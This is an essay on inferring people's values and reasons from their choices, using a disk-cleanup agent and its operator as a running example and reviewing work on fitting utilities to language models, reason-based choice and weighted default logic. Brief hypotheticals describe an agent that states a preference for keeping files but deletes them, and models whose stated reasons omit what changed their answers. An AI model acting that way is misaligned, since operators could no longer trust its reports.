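If the architectural account is right, there may be a fact about the operator's values that no amount of behaviour would reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand.

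Looking at Alice's reasoning could settle the matter. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above 50%, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below 50%. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if we know what her internal states stand for, which is the problem Cappelen and Dever raise about neural networks.

However, Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the two versions of Alice would act differently if she could see Bob's cards, so her case doesn't show that behaviour leaves her values undetermined. To test the architectural claim, we need explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation.

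The habit explanation is a good test. One operator might compare the outcomes of keeping and deleting each folder, while another looks up matching responses, as Block's machine does. Most of us would say that only the first was acting on a preference, so the architectural account is more intuitive here.

The reversed explanation is different. Suppose one program gives each option a score and picks the highest, while another gives each option a penalty and picks the lowest. The code differs, but no engineer would conclude that the second program wants high penalties. Whether the number is positive or negative seems to matter only if the number also does something else, such as driving learning or producing pleasure. So the architectural account is right that there can be further facts about how a system chooses, but two explanations can differ on paper without differing about any such fact.

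### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers now apply similar methods to AI systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², and adjusted these numbers to fit the rule

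> probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ turns a difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. If one set of numbers fits all the choices well, the preferences are coherent in the sense that they follow a single ranking.

Larger models fitted better and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger.

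The rule is itself an assumed planner. It assumes that a model picks what it values more, with some noise, and that the model answers honestly when asked which outcome it would prefer. The saboteur's agent could state a coherent preference for files to survive and still destroy them.

The wording and layout of a question can also change the answer. Mazeika and colleagues account for order by presenting each pair both ways and pooling the results. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all outcomes. But a model that chose an outcome every time it came first and 76% of the time when it came second would have a pooled rate of 88%, the same as a model that chose it 88% of the time in either order. Pooling is reasonable for estimating an average preference, but an operator gets the model's answer to the particular form of the question they ask.

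### Preferences that don't carry over

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They think a better test is to change an option and see whether the preference changes sensibly. If a model prefers *a* to *b*, it should normally also prefer an improved version of *a* to *b*.

They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. Another model checked the order, and they kept 100 of these "ladders". The model being tested then chose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. It passed on a ladder and alternative if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

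| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest of the three models did worse than the middle one, so coherence didn't simply grow with size. Reasoning before answering helped all three.

A model can fail the test because of a single changed answer out of 20, even if it otherwise chooses the option steadily more often as the option improves. But a model that ignored the improvements and chose every version equally often would pass. The exact percentages therefore matter less than how common reversals were in all three models.

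*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirms that the standard method predicts choices well. Utilities fitted to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the average accuracy was 94.3%, although Ajayi and colleagues found reversals in at least a quarter of that model's tests. The two studies used different outcomes, but their results do not contradict each other. A ranking can predict new pairings of familiar options very well and still fail when someone changes the options or asks the model to act.

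The effect of reasoning raises the planner problem again, because the pass rates fit two explanations. Each model may have fairly stable values, in which case reasoning improves the planner by helping the model apply them with fewer mistakes. Or the model may have no settled view about many of these outcomes, in which case reasoning changes the reward by leading the model to construct a more consistent view.

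The disk agent's operator can at least compare its stated preferences with its conduct. Suppose the agent says in 95% of trials that it would rather preserve an unprotected folder than free 10 gigabytes, but deletes such folders in half of its actual jobs. A behaviourist has no reason to treat the answers as more revealing than the deletions, since the agent is disposed to produce both. An interpreter would look for a mistake that explains the deletions, such as a failure to check for backups. If the agent does check and still deletes the folders, the operator should stop relying on the utilities fitted to its answers when deciding which disks to give it.

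## Learning which features matter, not only which option is preferred

Suppose the disk agent has a year of records in which its operator moved 400 old files to an archive server and never deleted one. The agent can reasonably infer that the operator ranks archiving above deleting. But this ranking doesn't cover options that have never come up, such as a recycle bin that keeps files for a month. If the agent knew why the operator archives files, it could often work out what the operator would think of the recycle bin.

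### Choosing by properties

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, offer a theory of choice that includes such reasons. If someone asks why you became a teacher and not a banker, answering that you preferred teaching explains very little. You explain more by answering that teaching helps people learn, banking makes money, and you care more about helping people learn. Their theory has three parts.

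1. *Options have properties.* Some belong to the option itself, as when a yoghurt is low-fat. Some belong to the situation, as when music is playing in the shop. Others depend on both, as when a yoghurt is the cheapest on the shelf.
2. *Only some properties motivate the person in a given context.* Nobody cares whether a yoghurt's label has an odd number of letters, and a shopper may care about fat only when something brings their diet to mind.
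3. *A weighing relation ranks sets of properties.* The person disregards the properties that don't motivate them and picks the option whose remaining properties rank highest.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with guests choosing fruit at a dinner party. Bonnie always takes the largest fruit. Pauline thinks it rude to take the last fruit of any kind, and cares about size only after that. From a basket of two small apples and one big banana, Bonnie takes the banana and Pauline takes an apple. If the host adds a second big banana, Pauline takes a banana too. No fixed ranking of fruit can represent her choices, because she takes an apple over a banana from one basket and a banana over an apple from the other. The theory can represent them because "not the last of its kind" is one of the properties that motivate her. A third guest, Coco, doesn't care which fruit he gets unless there is chocolate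 in the basket, which makes him hungry and leads him to choose by size. The properties that motivate Coco change with the context, while Pauline's stay the same.

The theory can represent any pattern of choice that meets two conditions. First, the person must treat options with the same properties alike. Second, if the person has at some time chosen a set of properties when each rival set now on offer was available, they must be willing to choose it again. Many patterns that look irrational meet these conditions, including tendencies to pick the middle option and to react to the wording of a choice. Someone who reliably archived one of two files with exactly the same properties and deleted the other would fail the first condition.

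Whether two files have the same properties depends on which properties the researcher lists. If the list includes "being this particular file on this particular Tuesday", any pattern of choice fits the theory, so it explains nothing. Dietrich and List therefore treat the list as a hypothesis about what could plausibly matter to the person.

Even with a sensible list, a property can fit every choice without being anyone's reason. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers the taste of coffee to that of peppermint tea. If the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, the theory that only cup colour matters predicts every choice correctly. Dietrich and List accept that several explanations can fit the same choices. They suggest looking for properties that make a difference to what the person chooses, using other evidence such as what the person says,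 and preferring simpler explanations. But to find out whether a property makes a difference, a learner needs cases in which it varies independently, such as tea served in a red cup.

### Reversibility or approval

The same problem arises with the operator's 400 archived files. The operator may care about reversibility, since anyone can restore a file from the archive, or about the approval of a manager who has always liked the archive. Both hypotheses fit every past choice, but they predict different choices if the manager decides that old files should be permanently deleted.

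| Case | Properties of archiving | Properties of deleting | Prediction if only reversibility matters | Prediction if only approval matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 past files | Reversible, approved | Neither | Archive | Archive |
| The manager wants old files erased | Reversible | Approved | Archive | Delete |

Suppose the agent initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. Both predict the past choices equally well, so the odds are still 1 to 1 after 400 files, and another 400 of the same kind wouldn't change them. Now the manager asks for the old files to be deleted, and the operator archives the next one anyway. If the operator has a 10% chance of making a mistake in an unfamiliar case, this choice has a 90% probability under the reversibility hypothesis and a 10% probability under the approval hypothesis. The odds become 9 to 1 in favour of reversibility. A second such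 choice, with an independent chance of a mistake, would make them 81 to 1.

Dietrich and List's account of prediction shows why the past choices couldn't settle this. A cautious learner makes a prediction only if the sets of properties on offer match those in some earlier case. It would make none here, since the operator has never had to choose between an option that was only reversible and one that was only approved. A bolder learner disregards any property that it thinks doesn't motivate the person, so the new case can look just like the old ones. It predicts archiving if it thinks that only reversibility matters, and deletion if it thinks that only approval matters. The bolder learner can predict much more, but its predictions depend on its having identified the right reason.

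The operator may care about both reversibility and the manager's approval. Archiving against the manager's wishes would then show that reversibility outweighs approval, but not that approval doesn't matter. To find out whether approval matters, the agent should look for a choice between equally reversible options, such as two archive servers when the manager prefers one of them.

The agent can also ask the operator, "If your manager told you to erase these for good, would you want me to do it?" The hypotheses predict different answers to this question. "Do you like being able to undo things?" is much less useful, because someone who cared only about the manager's approval would probably say yes too. The agent might also find in its records a week when the manager asked for deletions. It shouldn't forge a request from the manager to see what happens, since that would deceive the operator and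 might destroy files. If the agent will only ever handle files that the manager wants archived, it doesn't need to know the answer, because the best action is the same under both hypotheses.

### Why an outcome is valued

The operator probably does not care about reversibility for its own sake. Schwarz makes a related point about rain, which is a good reason to carry an umbrella even though few people have any basic desire about rain. People want to stay warm and dry, and the rain is a reason because it means that the umbrella will help. Schwarz argues that Dietrich and List's theory covers what ultimately matters to a person but leaves out facts like the rain, which connect what matters to the available options.

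The missing backup is a fact of this kind, since nobody cares about missing backups for their own sake. A learner that listed "has no backup" as a motivating property might predict many choices correctly but also wrongly predict that the operator would protect a folder of junk because it had no backup.

De Font-Reaulx argues that a learner must therefore represent why people value an outcome. Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want to catch flu. A utility function can assign high numbers to both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but those numbers don't show that she values the vaccine *because* she wants to avoid flu. A learner that saw her at the clinic might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no grounds for predicting that she will avoid a colleague with a cough.

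De Font-Reaulx proposes representing a person's values as a network, with arrows from each outcome to the others that the person expects it to affect. For the operator, one arrow might run from archiving a file to being able to restore it, and another from being able to restore it to being able to answer a client's question next year. If the company announces that it will wipe the archive server on Friday, the first arrow disappears, and the agent can predict that the operator will want the files somewhere else. An agent that had learned only that archiving is good would keep moving files to that server.

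He thinks this matters more as machines become more capable. Spotify can predict which unfamiliar bands someone will enjoy from the tastes of millions of other listeners. But a machine that can cause unprecedented events can't rely on such statistics, and must work out what people would think of those events from what they already care about.

De Font-Reaulx's criticism of existing methods is partly unfair. Inverse reinforcement learning already distinguishes the reward for a state from the value of what may follow it, so a learner with a good model of infection could attribute to Miriam a reward for being free of flu and none for the injection. He himself says that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for representing such links. The harder problem is that her visit to the clinic is consistent with her valuing either the injection itself or being free of flu. A network of values helps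 the learner find cases where these explanations differ, such as what she would do if she turned out to be immune.

### Evaluative concepts before preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, deny that preferences are basic. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct their preferences from reasons, which involve concepts such as honesty, beauty and health that both describe a thing and evaluate it. A learner that doesn't know which concepts a person applied is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in a way they would endorse.

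They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person first *evaluates* the options, judging each by several concepts, and then *commensurates* these judgements, weighing them against one another to produce a ranking, perhaps with gaps. Finally, the person *decides* what to do in light of that ranking. In the disk case, the operator might judge that archiving a folder of customer complaints is prudent but disrespects the customers' privacy, settle how much each judgement matters here, and then act.

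Some of these concepts are much more complicated than the properties in the fruit example. Anyone can see whether a banana is big, but to judge whether an action is *helpful*, one must work out what another person is trying to achieve and whether the action brought it closer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may supply an approximate grasp of many such concepts, because the models learn from how people use the words. The researchers would put that knowledge inside a more structured model of human decisions, since they doubt that language models alone are good models of people.

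The gaps in the ranking are deliberate. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they are likely to be poor, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without regarding the two as equally good, and a utility function can't represent this because it gives every option a number on one scale. Dietrich and List's theory can leave two sets of properties unranked, but it then selects neither option if the only two available have those properties. The three-stage model handles the case better because it has a separate stage for deciding what to do when the ranking doesn't settle the choice. An agent that found such a gap would also know to leave the choice to the person.

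So far, the proposal is more a research programme than a method. A learner that sees only the final choice has to infer the concepts, the weighing and the decision rule all at once, so it has even more explanations to choose from than a learner that assumes a single reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone may not contain enough information, so they also turn to language.

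### Reasons as weighted rules

Reasons can also be represented using what logicians call default rules, which hold unless something interferes, such as "if deleting a file would be irreversible, don't delete it". John Horty treats a reason as the "if" part of a default rule that applies to the case. According to a review of his book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he builds on Raymond Reiter's logic, which adds default rules to an ordinary logical theory.

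Horty's version ranks the rules but can't add them up. Suppose irreversibility outranks a request from the manager, and also outranks a nearly full disk. Irreversibility then wins even when the manager has asked *and* the disk is nearly full, unless someone writes an extra rule for that combination. Graff developed numeric default logic to solve this problem by giving each rule a weight. In an invented example, positive numbers favour deleting a folder and negative numbers count against it:

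> manager's request (0.4) + nearly full disk (0.5) + irreversibility (−0.8) = 0.1

Irreversibility outweighs either reason for deletion on its own, but the two reasons together narrowly outweigh irreversibility. In this logic, a conclusion follows only when the total passes a threshold. If the thresholds were 0.2 and −0.2, no conclusion would follow from a total of 0.1, and a sensible agent would ask the operator.

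Other facts change a reason's weight without favouring either option, and the logic represents them by multiplication. If the folder contains only rough drafts, that fact might multiply the weight of irreversibility by 0.25, weakening it to −0.2. If a script can regenerate the files, that fact multiplies the weight by 0, which cancels the reason. Both facts are defeaters, but a fact can also strengthen a reason. If the folder contains the only evidence in a court case, the multiplier might be 2.

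Graff also sketches how a program could learn the weights by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. After each prediction, the program changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In a simple version, suppose the operator keeps the folder in the example, a choice represented by a target of −1. The total of 0.1 was too high by 1.1. With a step size of 0.1, each of the three weights falls by 0.11, to 0.29, 0.39 and −0.91. The new total is −0.23, which correctly favours keeping the folder.

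All three weights changed by the same amount because all three facts were present, and the operator's choice didn't show which of them mattered. The same thing happens with the 400 archived files. If the weights for reversibility and approval both start at 0, and the target for archiving is 1, gradient descent raises each to about 0.5. When the manager asks for deletion, archiving scores 0.5 for being reversible and deletion scores 0.5 for being approved, so the options tie and the program predicts neither. Different starting weights would have led to different final weights. A learned weight measures how much a reason matters only if the training cases separate that reason from the others.

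The main advantage of this logic is that people can read the result. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, an engineer can see that the weight for a full disk was too high, or that nobody had included a rule about court cases. The disadvantage is that it puts every reason on one scale. The person choosing between poverty and political repression isn't facing a tie, even if the total is near zero, because a slightly higher salary in the repressive country would break a tie but needn't settle their choice. *A Logic of Weighted Reasons for Explainable Inference in AI* (Pandzic and Graff, 2024) describes two ways of combining weighted reasons. One applies rules selectively to build up a consistent set of conclusions, and the other pools all the reasons for and against. Both assign weights to reasons, so a learner would still need a way to mark reasons that the person has not weighed against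 each other.

Graff denies that AI systems have moral reasons of their own, but he argues that in limited domains such a program might respond to the features that matter morally. That may be all the operator of a disk agent needs.

### Habits and mistakes

Every method described so far can misread a choice that the person didn't make for a reason. The operator may archive files only because an old checklist said to. A habitual choice stays the same even when its point disappears. If the company installs a system that can restore any deleted file, reversibility no longer favours archiving. An operator who cared only about reversibility should then start to use whichever option is quicker, while one acting from habit will keep archiving. An operator who wants the manager's approval may also keep archiving, so the agent should look for a case in which the manager doesn't care which option is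 used.

Mistakes tend to show up later, when the person finds out what happened and tries to correct it. If the operator sends a file to the wrong server on Monday and moves it on Tuesday, Tuesday's choice is much better evidence of what the operator wanted. Failed plans can also be evidence of what someone wanted. An operator who starts to copy a folder to the archive, runs out of space and gives up was evidently trying to preserve it.

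Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend assuming that people make fairly good use of limited time and attention. Habits then make sense as a way to save planning effort, and a learner should give more weight to choices people make after longer thought. If the operator archives most files within a second but spends ten minutes on one folder before deleting it, the deletion may reveal more than a hundred quick choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this approach may also avoid the problem of telling a person's values from their errors. It probably does rule out absurd explanations, such as that the operator always aims at the opposite of what they want, but only because it assumes that people are roughly rational.

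A habit may also rest on a reason that the person no longer thinks about. The operator may have begun archiving files ten years ago after losing a client's contract. If so, the agent shouldn't conclude that reversibility doesn't matter to the operator just because they archive files without thinking. It would do better to point out that deleted files are now recoverable, give the operator time to consider this, and see whether they want to change the routine.

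### Reasons that people give

Asking people for their reasons is quicker than waiting for informative choices, but they may give a reason that sounds better than the one they acted on. The operator might say "I like to be able to undo things" because it sounds more professional than "I want my manager to be pleased with me". Language models also leave out considerations that changed their answers, so people who study these models face the same problem.

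The agent can spot a rationalisation when the stated reason predicts the wrong choice. If it finds in the records that the operator permanently deletes files whenever the manager is on holiday, the operator's remark about undoing things was at best incomplete. The agent can test for this by asking the operator to predict their own choice before a new case comes up, then comparing the prediction with what they do. A prediction is harder to tailor than an explanation, because the operator doesn't yet know what they will have to justify.

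Dietrich and List suggest that people may know which properties they care about better than they know what makes them care. For example, the operator may correctly say that reversibility matters to them but not realise that they think about it only when the software shows a red warning. An interview could then help the agent identify reversibility as the property that matters, but the agent would have to compare the operator's choices with and without the warning to learn its effect.

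Some psychologists believe that reasons don't usually cause what people do, and that people mostly produce them to justify themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a machine could still use such reasons if it is looking for a justified basis for action rather than the cause of a choice. This reply is sensible when the operator wants to live by the reason they give. An operator who praises reversibility and then deletes things in a hurry might be grateful for an agent that slows them down. But an agent that needs to predict what the operator will delete should trust their past behaviour over their stated reason.

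### From the operator's reasons to what the agent should do

Even a perfectly accurate account of someone's motivating reasons doesn't establish whether those reasons are good. De Font-Reaulx asks, without answering, whether a machine should help someone to smoke if they do so only because they falsely believe that it has little effect on their health. Data on the person's choices can reveal such a false belief, because those choices should change once they learn the truth. Telling the person the truth is usually better than either handing over the cigarettes or secretly withholding them.

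Other bad reasons can't be distinguished from good ones in the data. Suppose the operator archives customer records, even when customers have asked the company to erase them, because the records might be useful one day. The operator has no false beliefs, isn't acting from habit and describes the reason honestly. A learner could give this reason exactly the weight the operator gives it and predict every choice. The same could be true if the operator were archiving the records to blackmail the customers.

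We need three further premises to infer what the agent ought to do from what moves the operator. The fact that moves the operator must really count in favour of the action. It must also count in favour of the *agent's* doing it, given the agent's job. And there must be no stronger reason against it, such as a customer's right to have the record erased. The choices the agent has observed support none of these premises. A desire-based theory of reasons doesn't supply them either, because it leaves open how much the operator's reason weighs and whether the agent shares it.

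Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly object that expected utility theory, the standard theory of how to choose under uncertainty, covers how to satisfy preferences but not whether those preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. For the disk agent, those people would include the customers as well as the operator and the manager. A good assistant would usually respect the operator's wish to keep files recoverable, but wouldn't keep records that the customers had a right to erase.

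An agreed standard can also be wrong, particularly if the people who lose by it had no say. It is still better than adopting the operator's reasons outright, because the agent can check those reasons against it. The agent can also use what it has learned about those reasons. If it knows that the operator keeps complaint records to spot faulty products, it can offer to save the product numbers and erase the customers' names. An agent that knew only that the operator prefers archiving to deleting would have no reason to suggest this.
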